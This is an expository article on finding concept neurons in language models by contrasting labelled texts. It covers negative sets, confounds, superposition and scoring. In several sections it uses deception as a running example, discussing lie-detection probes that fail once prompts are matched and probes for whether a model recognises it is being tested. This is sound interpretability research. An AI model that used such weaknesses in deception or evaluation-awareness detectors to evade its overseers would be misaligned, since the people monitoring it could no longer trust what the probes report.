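# Finding concept neurons by contrasting labelled texts, and testing whether the labels fit the model

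## What it means to find a neuron for a concept

A concept neuron is a single unit in a neural network whose activity correlates with a property that people have a word for, such as the sentiment of a film review or the language of a sentence. Researchers usually look for one by running a language model on two sets of texts, one with the property and one without it, and picking out the units that respond most differently to the two. They then name the units after the property. Papers describe knowledge neurons, language neurons and expert units, and a researcher who sorted texts into lies and honest statements could find a "deception neuron" the same way. The procedure takes few resources and works for anything that a person can label. But the label comes from the person who sorted the texts, and the model may divide them in some other way.

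### Neurons and activations

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most predict the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. Both blocks add their results to the residual stream.

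The MLP has a hidden layer, and a neuron is one unit of that hidden layer. As Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, describes it, the neuron receives the residual stream at one position in the text, applies its weights and a nonlinear function, and outputs one number. That number is the neuron's activation. For neuron j at token t,

a_j(t) = g(w_j · x_t),

where x_t is the residual stream as it enters the block, w_j the neuron's weights and g the nonlinear function. Many recent models multiply in a second weighted sum, which complicates the formula but still leaves one number per neuron per token. OpenCoder-1.5B, the small code-writing model that Wilam studied, has 24 layers of 6,144 neurons, or 147,456 in all, and each of them produces a new activation at every token.

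Researchers use the word "neuron" in different ways. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, count any single dimension of any component as a neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, keep the word for units that the architecture itself singles out. The residual stream's coordinates don't qualify, because one could mix them reversibly, undo the mixing in the weights that read from them, and get a model that computes exactly the same thing. There is therefore little reason to expect any one coordinate to mean something. In the MLP's hidden layer, the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so the weights can't undo such mixing in the same way. This makes training somewhat more likely to align meaningful properties with single units, but doesn't guarantee it. The difference does seem to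 have practical effects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used MLP neurons instead of dimensions of the MLP's output.

### From two sets of texts to a list of neurons

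The texts with the property form the positive set, and the texts for comparison form the negative set. The contrast is the comparison of a neuron's activations on the two. In its simplest form it is a difference of averages,

d_j = (average of a_j over the positive set) − (average of a_j over the negative set),

which the researcher computes for every neuron before sorting the neurons by d_j and keeping the top few, or the top one per cent. Studies differ in how they score the difference and at which tokens they read it, but the outcome is a ranked list. A ranked list always has a top, so the method will return some "deception neurons" for any two sets of texts whatever, including two that someone divided by tossing a coin.

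Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, did this on a large scale. They defined a concept as nothing more than a set of sentences that contain it and a set that do not, with 100 to 1,000 sentences in each, and assembled 1,641 concepts, all of them senses of words in the lexical database WordNet. For each sentence they took a unit's highest response at any token, then measured how well that one number separated the positive sentences from the negative ones. The units that did best they called expert units. In one model, RoBERTa-L, the median word sense had seven experts among 221,184 units. (Suau and colleagues took units from the attention blocks as well as the MLPs, so not all of the experts are neurons in the strict sense.)

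In what Sajjad and colleagues call neuron search, researchers start from a concept and look for neurons. In concept search, they start from a neuron, collect the texts that activate it most, and look for what those texts have in common. Neuron search scales far better because nobody has to read the texts, but it can only find neurons for concepts that somebody thought of beforehand.

### The sentiment neuron and the language localiser

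The best-known concept neuron was found in an LSTM, a pre-transformer design that reads text one step at a time. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained the network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels, to predict the next byte of text. They then fitted a simple sentiment classifier on its 4,096 units and noticed from the classifier's weights that nearly all the sentiment information seemed to come from a single unit. On IMDB film reviews, that unit's values formed two separate peaks, and a threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

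Radford and colleagues then held the unit at a fixed positive or negative value while the network generated reviews. The reviews were favourable or unfavourable to match, though some of the unfavourable ones still contained favourable sentences. Most later lists of neurons lack such evidence because, as Wilam remarks, researchers rarely test them causally. Radford and colleagues left open the question of why the network put sentiment into one unit.

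The other precursor comes from brain imaging. The location of language areas varies somewhat from person to person, so averaging people's scans at fixed coordinates blurs them. In *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) located the areas in each person separately, using one fixed contrast that takes 15 to 20 minutes of scanning. Participants read ordinary sentences ("the dog chased the cat all day long") and lists of pronounceable non-words ("boker desh he the driles"). The regions that responded more to the sentences counted as that person's candidate language regions. A fixed contrast that picks out units for a function in this way is called a localiser.

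Fedorenko and colleagues took it as known that some regions respond more to sentences than to non-words. They used the localiser to select regions, which further experiments, on separate data, would then investigate. They also worried that a region might respond more to sentences merely because sentences are more interesting and make the reader more alert. In a second experiment they added a memory task that is harder for non-words, which should make readers more attentive to the non-words, and the activations looked much the same. The localiser is still in use, and *The cerebellum specializes for language*, a recent imaging study, describes it as working for both reading and listening, and across different tasks and diverse languages.

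AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the localiser to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and defined its "language network" as the units whose activations differed most between the two sets, up to 1% of the total. These units were dimensions of the residual stream at the end of each layer, not MLP neurons. When they ablated the units by overriding their activations, performance on language tests fell sharply, while ablating the same number of random units had little effect. The ablation was necessary because the evidence that contrasting sentences with non-words isolates language comes from people, and a model's units could respond differently to the two sets for other reasons.

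### What the name "deception neuron" can claim

Suppose that a contrast between deceptive and honest texts puts some neuron at the top of the list. Calling it the deception neuron can mean any of these things, and each takes more evidence than the one before:

1. The neuron's activation differs between these two sets of texts.
2. Its activation also tracks deception on new texts.
3. The model uses the neuron in handling deception.
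4. Deception is a category of the model's own.

The contrast supports the first claim, provided that the difference is not a fluke, and it supports nothing further down the list.

A label that fits a unit on one collection of texts may not fit it on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, read the sentences that most activated individual units of BERT, an early transformer. On questions from the website Quora, unit 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages its top sentences reported dated events, and in novels they had characters pulling documents and business cards out of briefcases and pockets. Across four collections of text, the average unit showed 2.5 distinct patterns, each convincing on its own collection. Random directions in the same space, which don't correspond to single units, showed patterns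 about as often as the units did. These units were dimensions of BERT's final embedding, where the argument of Elhage and colleagues gives little reason to expect meaning, so MLP neurons may well do better. But a contrast between questions about songs and other Quora questions would presumably have ranked unit 221 high, without showing that the label fails on other texts.

A neuron may also track a concept faithfully without affecting what the model does. Sajjad and colleagues note that methods which match neurons to concepts do not show how much those neurons matter to the model's performance. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the output, as Radford and colleagues did. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares a model's internal states under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions and reports a few "deception-associated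 features". These features are not neurons; they come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few learned components. By its own account, the study ran no causal test, so it shows only that the features are associated with deception.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a system's output can be deceptive in form because a human author specified it that way, even if the system has no deceptive objective. Similarly, a positive set for deception can be full of lies without showing the model deceiving on its own initiative. The lies may have been written by people, in which case the model is only reading them. Or they may be answers the model gave when instructed to lie, in which case the neuron may be responding to the instruction.

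The claim about the model's own categories depends on the difference between an experimenter category and a model concept. An experimenter category is the class by which a person sorted the texts. A model concept is a distinction that the model itself draws across varied inputs and uses in its computation, though there are rival accounts of what that takes. The two can be confused when they fit the same examples. A dog that barks at anyone who comes to the door with a bag and then leaves may seem to its family to recognise postmen, if the postman is the only such visitor. The label "postman" would stop fitting the barking once a courier called. Similarly, a model might separate a set of deceptive texts from a set of honest ones because the deceptive texts are mostly fiction. Model concepts also need not be ones that people already have. Elhage and colleagues allow for features that nobody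 would recognise at first, such as a chemical structure useful to a protein-folding network.

In a Python example from Wilam, two obvious human categories, the word "for" and its grammatical role, both fit the neurons badly. The word opens a loop, which repeats some instructions, and it also occurs in comprehensions, which build a list in a single expression. For each use, Wilam took the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to it, after subtracting their response to the same word elsewhere. The sets for the two uses shared about a quarter of their neurons, compared with 5% expected by chance and 87% when the same measurement was repeated. The measured overlap probably understates what the two uses have in common, since the subtraction removes much of what the word itself contributes. A second result is harder to attribute to the method. A loop at the left margin and a loop indented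 inside other code have the same grammatical role but reach the model as different tokens, and their sets shared only about half their neurons. Neurons can still be useful to the model when their labels don't describe what they are useful for. In 14 of the 16 Python constructs on which Wilam tried this method, zeroing the chosen neurons hurt prediction more than zeroing random neurons did.

### Why a neuron may have no single correct label

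A neuron may have no single right name. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that one neuron might respond to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. Such neurons appear to be common. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Even so, automated tools that describe neurons have tended to assume one concept for each, a criticism made in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025).

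The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed how this can happen in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. These directions interfere with one another, but rare features seldom occur together, so the network can tolerate the interference. Larger spaces have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

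A little arithmetic shows what this does to a contrast. Treat the two dimensions as two neurons and turn the pentagon so that feature A lies along neuron 1. Feature A then raises neuron 1 by 1. The neighbouring features, B and E, raise it by 0.31 each (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the two far ones, C and D, lower it by 0.81. A contrast between texts with and without A makes neuron 1 the A neuron. A contrast for B also gives it a positive score, and one for C gives it a strongly negative one, and all of these results are correct. In general, if feature i adds W_ij to neuron j for each unit of its strength, then

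d_j = Σ_i W_ij (p_i − n_i),

where p_i and n_i are the average strengths of feature i in the positive and the negative set. Real neurons add a nonlinear function to this picture, but the lesson carries over: whatever differs between the two sets enters the sum, whether or not the experimenter had it in mind.

How badly this affects real language models is less clear than it seemed in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons in large language models rarely matched clean features. Arora and colleagues have since found that about 200 MLP neurons can account almost perfectly for the choice between singular and plural verbs, which is as compact as the accounts sparse autoencoders provide. But this is evidence about sets of neurons and tells us little about any single one. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and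 colleagues (2026) object that studies built on hand-picked prompts implicitly assume the model's computations follow human task categories. They used no labels, and grouped neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that tend to matter to the same predictions. After the article "an", one group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel. Removing all six disrupts most predictions there, but removing any one does almost no damage because the others have the same effect. A researcher who tested them one at a time could therefore conclude that none of them had anything to do with "an".

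## Choosing the two sets of texts

A contrast reflects every difference between the two sets, so its result depends on the negative set as much as on the positive one. Suppose the positive sentences use the word "note" in its musical sense. If the negative sentences never contain the word, a neuron that responds to it in any sense will separate the two sets perfectly. If the negative sentences are about notes left on the fridge, only a neuron that responds differently to the two senses will score well.

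### With and without the keyword

Suau and colleagues included both kinds of negative set among their 1,641 concepts. For the 1,344 "sense" concepts, the positive sentences use a keyword in one particular meaning and the negative sentences don't contain the keyword. For the 297 "homograph" concepts, the negative sentences use the same keyword in another meaning. They counted a concept as acquired if at least one of the model's units separated the two sets almost perfectly. They measured the separation by average precision, which is 1 when every positive sentence gets a higher activation than every negative one.

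GPT-2 Large acquired 202 of the sense concepts (15.03%) but only 10 of the homograph concepts (3.37%). For RoBERTa-L the figures were 14.66% and 5.05%. The real gap in these models is wider, because Suau and colleagues required a score of 0.997 for sense concepts and only 0.985 for homographs. For each kind, they picked the threshold at which the share of acquired concepts correlated best with the models' results on standard language tests. Three of the four smallest models acquired a larger share of the homographs than of the sense concepts (5.72% against 1.04% in BERT-B, for example), possibly because of the lower threshold. Comparing the best score that any unit reached on each concept is fairer, since this involves no threshold. In RoBERTa-L the best unit scored above 0.90 on almost every sense concept, while the best scores on homographs varied widely and were often poor.

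Label errors may explain some of this. Suau and colleagues took their sentences from a weakly annotated collection that they acknowledge contains inconsistencies. A sentence with the wrong meaning does little harm in a sense concept, because it still contains the keyword. In a homograph concept, the same error puts the sentence in the wrong set, so even a neuron that distinguished the meanings perfectly would score lower. It is also possible, as they suggest, that distinguishing the meanings of a homograph takes several units together.

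The choice of negatives also changes which units rank highest. One of the sense concepts is "chair" meaning a professorship, and one of the homograph concepts contrasts that meaning with the piece of furniture. Suau and colleagues took the top 1% of units for each concept. The units on both lists made up 57.5% of the units on either, so the lists shared about 73% of their members. More than a quarter of the top "professorship" units therefore depended on the choice of negatives.

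Some studies use the rest of their dataset as the negative set. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks MLP units by Suau and colleagues' method and counts every input with a different label as negative. With this design, adding a concept to the dataset can change the scores for every other concept.

Brain imaging has a tradition of closer controls. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) adapted several of them to look for the units (dimensions of the residual stream) that language models use for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. In one positive story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In the matching negative story, a printed bus schedule is out of date because the agency has changed the departure time. Both stories contain a false representation of the world, which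 is a person's belief in the first and a printed schedule in the second. In another design, both texts tell the same story about an offer of money that a glitch has altered, and only the final question differs. It is about what the recipient believes in one text and how much money he will end up with in the other.

Negatives can also vary in how similar they are to the target concept. *XCOMPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, pairs each of 521 concepts with others that belong to the same broad category, share some of its properties, often appear in the same contexts, or are chosen at random. Scoring a neuron separately against each kind of negative would indicate how finely it distinguishes concepts. For example, a neuron that separates robins from random objects but not from sparrows is a poor candidate for a robin neuron.

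### Where to get the texts

The quickest way to get the texts is to write a few sentences by hand. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses about three to eight sentences per concept, in Chinese and English. Some name the concept and others only describe it, such as "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" for Paris, so that a response to the name alone can't explain the whole result. The experimenter can check every word of so small a set. Wilam objects that a template fixes every factor, so the result depends on choices nobody stated. For instance, if every sentence is short and ends with the concept, a neuron's score may hold only for sentences like that.

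Samples of real text vary in the way the model's ordinary input does, so a neuron's score is less likely to depend on one peculiar wording. But the experimenter doesn't know what else varies with the label, and the model may have seen the texts in training.

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the property under study. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used BLiMP, a benchmark that has 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. In seven models, they looked for the residual-stream units that distinguished the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, so they differ little in topic, length or style. However, the units may be tracking surprise rather than the grammatical rule, since ungrammatical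 sentences are also surprising.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested for this by replacing nouns or verbs in the grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, making the sentences odd in meaning but still grammatical. The units that responded to the odd meanings had a 13.33% overlap with the units for agreement (the matching of subject and verb, for example). The units for different kinds of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23%, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. This conclusion is less certain because the agreement units overlapped less with the units for other grammatical phenomena (only 6% to 8%) than with the units for odd meanings. Some of the agreement units probably respond to any unexpected word.

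In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) built the negative passages in two ways. For seven concepts, such as hedging and causation, a program removed or replaced the words that signalled the concept in each positive passage. For ten others, such as academic tone, Agarwal sampled unrelated passages from other sources. Agarwal trained probes, which are classifiers that predict a label from the model's activations, and scored them by how often they ranked a random positive passage above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. With sampled negatives, the probes scored above 0.90 for six concepts and between 0.70 and 0.90 for four. With rewritten negatives, they scored between 0.70 and 0.90 for two concepts and near chance for five.

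The concepts differ along with the negatives, so these results don't establish that sampled negatives produce false successes. Hedging depends on a few words in a passage of 300 to 500 tokens, and combining the activations of the whole passage into one reading, as Agarwal did, may well dilute the signal from those words. Academic tone affects nearly every sentence, so dilution is less likely. A fair comparison would need both kinds of negative for the same concept.

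Language models can also write the texts. For *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write answers that bring in a given concept, for less than $0.00006 each. The negatives, which were the same for every concept, were answers to ordinary instructions by Gemma-2, the model under study. They used these sets to find directions in the residual stream. Because different models wrote the two sets, any difference between GPT-4o-mini's prose and Gemma-2's can contribute to the contrast, and the same problem would arise in using the sets to find neurons. Wu and colleagues also made harder negatives, in which a word related to the concept appears in another sense, but used them only for testing.

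Generated texts may also differ from what the experimenter intended. Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 new stories for each of their conditions, partly because the models might have seen the published ones in training. They compared the new stories with the originals using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The stories differed in one condition, where the originals described only people's physical appearance but GPT-5's also described other things about them. This did no harm because the condition only had to avoid beliefs and desires, but it would have weakened a contrast about physical appearance.

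Wilam's alternative is a declared distribution. The experimenter lists the factors that surround the concept, measures how often each value of each factor occurs in a large corpus, and generates texts at those rates, logging every choice. The texts then vary much as real ones do, and the experimenter knows how they vary. This requires building a generator. For code, a parser can confirm the role of each word. Natural language would need a tagger for this, and its factors are harder to list.

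### Confounds and how to balance them

A confound is a property other than the concept that differs between the two sets. The table lists the usual confounds, with examples from a contrast between deceptive and honest texts.

| Confound | How it might arise | A way to balance it |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Only the deceptive texts contain words like "lie" and "pretend" | Use the same words in both sets, or in neither |
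| Topic | The deceptive texts are about fraud, the honest ones about cooking | Take both sets from the same topics in the same proportions |
| Length | The deceptive texts are longer | Sort the texts by length and take equal numbers from each band |
| Register (level of formality) | The deceptive texts are chatty, the honest ones formal | Rewrite both sets in one register |
| Position | The lie comes at the end of a text, the honest statement at the start | Read the activations at the same place in both |
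| Source | The deceptive texts come from novels, the honest ones from an encyclopedia | Take texts of both kinds from every source |
| Instructions in the prompt | Only the deceptive answers follow an order to lie | Put both kinds of answer after the same prompt |

Two sets of texts can be matched on some features and still differ in the one a probe learns. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes meant to detect whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. The test prompts came from standard benchmarks and the ordinary ones from a collection of real chats. The test prompts were longer (a median of 248 characters against 113), so Devbunova divided the prompts into 30 bands by length and took the same number of chats as test prompts from each band. A probe trained on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B told the two sets apart almost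 perfectly. Devbunova then had a language model rewrite the chat requests as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the chats in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect. The probe had evidently learned the layout and relied little on length or register. When both training sets included both layouts, the error fell to 7.2%.

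Some of the new prompts contained answers that the rewriting model had filled in, which hid part of the effect. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) constructs its pairs more carefully. Each of the 16 pairs presents the same task in two framings, matched in style, length and topic. The remaining difference is the wording that indicates a test or a real user, such as an explicit mention of a benchmark. This leaves the keyword confound, since a neuron that merely responds to words like "benchmark" would also separate the two framings.

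Instructions are a particular problem for research on deception, because the easiest way to get false statements from a model is to ask for them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models. The true answers followed a neutral prompt and the false ones a prompt that assigned a persona, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, so the prompt alone predicts the label perfectly. Most of the existing lie-detection probes did well on these answers in Llama 3.3 70B, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94 on the scale that Agarwal used. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both true and false answers after the same persona prompt, one probe dropped from 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328, both worse than guessing.

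The prompt may not be the whole explanation, because the new arrangement changed other things too. After a flat-earther prompt, a true answer disobeys the instruction and is also one the model was unlikely to give. An earlier probe had been trained on true and false answers to identical prompts, and its score barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. But von Klinski and colleagues devised questions on which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The same probe scored 0.032 on these questions because it rated the obedient answers as true. Their own probe, trained on a mixture that included questions where the prompt asks for the wrong answer, scored 0.976 when both true and false answers came after the persona prompt.

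Another option is to label answers by their content. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) does this for lies that a model tells without being asked, using a second model to sort the answers into honest and deceptive. For lies told on request, it still takes the label from the instruction. Labelling by content removes the instruction to lie, but the labels then depend on what the second model classifies as deception. The negative set also needs falsehoods that deceive nobody. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the standard of evidence in research on misaligned AI, existing deception probes often respond to sarcasm and to a model that recites or translates somebody else's lie. A negative set of only true statements does not prevent this.

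Topic is hard to balance between the two sets when a concept occurs mostly in certain fields. Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, looked in Qwen3.8-27B for neurons that carry abstract patterns such as the tipping point. One neuron in layer 22 responds mainly to tipping points, but also a little to ecology, thermodynamics and collective behaviour, where tipping points are common. Nordfors does not describe how the neuron maps were made, so this mixture could come from the choice of texts. It could also be a real property of the model, as Nordfors believes, because knowing a pattern's usual field helps to predict the next word. An experimenter could remove topic from the contrast by using tipping points from ecology, politics and cell biology as positives, and other patterns from the same three fields as negatives. If Nordfors is right, the neuron would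 still respond to topic.

### A worked case: the Python "for"

Wilam applied the declared distribution to 188 elements of Python, among them the word "for" as the start of a loop. The rates came from 253,398 public Python files. Each element has three sets of prompts, two of its own and one that all the elements share:

- Set A contains the element in its proper role. For "for", these are loops in eight basic shapes. Each shape appears in 90 versions, which combine five subject vocabularies, three places in a program, three amounts of surrounding code and two draws of names, making 720 prompts.
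- Set B contains the same word outside that role: in a comment, in a string, as part of a name, or in a comprehension.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any particular element.

Averaging over set A removes what is peculiar to single prompts, such as the name of a variable. Subtracting the average over set B removes the response to the word itself. Set C removes differences between neurons in their ordinary activity, which would otherwise make an excitable neuron look more selective than a quiet one. For neuron j, the result is

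profile_j = (average of z_j over A) − (average of z_j over B), with z_j = (a_j − μ_j) / σ_j,

where μ_j and σ_j are the neuron's mean activation and its spread on set C. A value of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop more strongly than to the word elsewhere, by twice its ordinary spread. Wilam computes μ_j and σ_j separately for different kinds of token and for each fifth of the prompt's length, because a neuron may behave differently on the first line of a program and twenty lines further down. If the words in A and B occur in the same kinds of position, μ_j cancels out.

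The top neurons for the loop and for a comprehension overlap by only about a quarter, and those for "if" as a statement and "if" inside an expression overlap by 0.27. These figures are low partly because of what the negative set, set B, contains. The loop's set B includes comprehensions, and vice versa. For words with more than one role, prompts that use the word in another role make up about a fifth of set B on average. A neuron that responds equally to both uses therefore scores lower on each and is less likely to reach either list.

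The overlap between indented loops and loops at the left margin, whose "for" is a different token, is about half, compared with about 0.84 between repeated draws of the same kind of loop. This comparison does not have this problem, because both sides use the same kinds of negatives. The model's initial representations of the two tokens are about as unrelated as those of any random pair. Across the twelve elements that have two different tokens in this way, the overlap ranges from 0.44 to 0.71, and it grows during training. The surrounding code differs as well as the token, since an indented loop sits inside a function.

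Surroundings do affect the result. Wilam had logged every choice, so reweighting the same prompts could show what another mix would have produced. Across the 188 elements, changing the mix moved the profile a median of 2.34 times as much as redrawing the prompts, and only four elements moved less than they did in a redraw. The ratio sounds worse than it is because redrawing had a small effect, changing the names and the surrounding code but keeping the eight basic shapes. The profiles before and after the change of mix still had a median cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean the same pattern across neurons), compared with 0.99 for a redraw. Still, two researchers who used different mixes could publish noticeably different lists of loop neurons without either having made a mistake.

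Wilam's sets also failed to meet their specification, which required companion elements, such as comparisons or assignments near a loop, to appear in sets A and B at rates that differed by no more than 0.15. For the eight elements to which this applies, the largest difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.68. Part of the imbalance came from how Wilam built set B, and part comes from Python itself, because the condition in an "if" statement is usually a comparison. Wilam could correct the imbalance for two of the eight elements, "for" and "with". The correction moved the profile of "for" by 2.95 times the effect of a redraw but left its list of neurons much the same. For "with", which opens a file or another resource and closes it afterwards, the profile moved by 5.50 times that effect, and the list changed.

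## Recording activations and scoring each neuron

The experimenter runs the model on both sets of texts, records the activations, and reduces them to one score per neuron. They must choose which units and tokens to read, how to combine activations across a text's tokens, how to score the difference between the sets, and where to cut off the ranked list. Any of these choices can change which neurons are selected.

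### Which units to read

Results from Suau and colleagues give some support to reading MLP neurons. For each type of layer in GPT-2 Large, they counted the concepts for which at least one unit reached an average precision of 0.95. The MLP's hidden layer had about 3.5 times as many such concepts as the layer that prepares the inputs to attention, and more than ten times as many as the attention and MLP output layers. The hidden layer also has more units, a third more than the attention input layer and four times as many as each output layer, but this probably explains only part of the gap.

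An experimenter can record a neuron's value before or after its nonlinear function. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, record it after, because the model sums those values and passes them on to the residual stream. *Psychological Concept Neurons* uses the values from before the function. Suppose a neuron's value before the function is −3 on the positive texts and −6 on the negative ones. These values separate the texts perfectly. But after GELU, a common nonlinear function, the neuron's output is practically zero on both, so the rest of the model receives almost nothing that distinguishes them.

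In models whose neurons multiply two branches together, Wilam records the product, which is the neuron's output. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) record only whether the first branch is above zero.

### From many tokens to one number

If a concept belongs to a particular word, it is natural to record activations at that word. Wilam records them at the first token of each Python element and requires that token to be the same in at least 80% of the prompts. Nineteen of the 188 elements failed this test. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to facts about people, such as their gender, and recorded activations only at the surnames, because first names often indicate gender.

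A property of a whole text, such as its language, does not belong to any single token. One solution is to record activations at the last token, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's activations can depend on the whole text. The model also uses these activations to predict the next word. *Psychological Concept Neurons* recorded activations at the last token of a prompt that asked the model which of five personality traits a questionnaire statement described. A neuron that scored well for extraversion may therefore have been helping to produce the answer "Extraversion".

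The alternatives are to take the mean or the maximum over all tokens. Suppose that, in a ten-token text, one neuron outputs 6 at a single token and 0 elsewhere, while another outputs 1 at every token. The first neuron scores higher by the maximum (6 to 1) but lower by the mean (0.6 to 1). Suau and colleagues used the maximum, which suits a concept that a single word can convey. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, adapted this method to find neurons for languages, but used the mean because they wanted neurons that stay active throughout a text. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the mean doesn't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns.

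Both are sensitive to the length of the text. A longer text gives a neuron more chances to reach a high value, so the maximum depends on length, although Suau and colleagues chose it to avoid this. If a neuron fires at random on one token in a hundred, it fires at least once in 18% of texts with 20 tokens and in 87% of texts with 200.

The first token can distort a neuron's mean activation. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes "super neurons" with exceptionally large weights, one of which produces a huge activation at the first token and barely activates on the rest of the text. If that first activation is 1,000, the neuron's mean is about 50 over 20 tokens and 25 over 40, so the mean mostly reflects the length of the text. Leaving out the first token solves this. Gurnee and colleagues skipped the first 50 tokens of program files, but they did so to avoid licence notices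 and other boilerplate.

### Five scores

The simplest score is the difference in means, d_j = m_j⁺ − m_j⁻, where m_j⁺ and m_j⁻ are the neuron's averages on the positive and the negative set. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, rank by its absolute size and call the method Probeless, since it trains no probe. For a property with more than two values, such as grammatical case, they add up the differences between the values:

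r_j = Σ |q_j(z) − q_j(z′)|, over all pairs of values z and z′,

where q_j(z) is the neuron's average activation on words with the value z. Both versions reward a response that is large in absolute terms, however erratic it is.

Welch's t divides the difference by its uncertainty:

t_j = (m_j⁺ − m_j⁻) / √( (s_j⁺)²/n⁺ + (s_j⁻)²/n⁻ ),

where s_j⁺ and s_j⁻ are the standard deviations of the neuron's activations within each set, and n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of texts. This rewards consistency. AlKhamissi and colleagues used it for their localiser, as did *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) in a search for grammar units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues first drop the sign of every activation, so a unit that goes from −3 to 3 gets no credit.

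A small difference can still give a high t. Quadrupling the number of texts roughly doubles t, and so does halving the scatter within the sets. Writing all the texts to one template is an easy way to reduce the scatter that much. Cohen's d, one of the scores in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), divides the difference between the two means by the pooled standard deviation of the sets, so it doesn't grow with the number of texts, but uniform texts inflate it too.

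Average precision uses only the order of the activations. The experimenter sorts the texts from the highest activation to the lowest and, at each positive text, notes what share of the texts so far are positive. The score is the average of these shares:

AP_j = (1/n⁺) Σ P_j(i), for i = 1 to n⁺,

where P_j(i) is the share at the i-th positive text. (Texts with equal activations count as one step.) This rewards a neuron for keeping negative texts out of the top of the list, and the size of its activations makes no difference. A neuron that falls reliably on positive texts gets a very low score, although it separates the sets just as well as one that rises. Kojima and colleagues therefore kept the bottom 1,000 neurons as well as the top 1,000, and found that overriding both groups usually controlled the language of the output better than overriding the top group alone.

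For rare concepts, average precision is much stricter than AUC, the score Agarwal used for probes, which is the chance that a random positive text outranks a random negative one. With 10 positive texts and 10,000 negative ones, 100 of which rank above all the positives, the AUC is 0.99 but the average precision is only 0.05. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether 18 such measures respond to missing and superfluous labels. Average precision and correlation passed, while AUC and recall (the share of positive texts on which the neuron fires) failed. The difference between AUC and average precision matters much less when the positive and negative sets are the same size.

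Tang and colleagues devised a score for comparing several languages, called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each language k, they measure the share of tokens at which the neuron is active, p_k, and divide by the sum over all languages, so that the shares p′_k add up to 1. Then

LAPE_j = −Σ p′_k log p′_k.

The value is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language, 0.69 if it is equally active in two, and 1.95 if it is equally active in all seven languages in the study. LAPE measures how exclusive the neuron is to particular languages, not how strongly it responds. Tang and colleagues also exclude neurons that rarely fire by requiring p_k to exceed a threshold in at least one language. The threshold was 0.515 in their largest model, LLaMA-2 70B.

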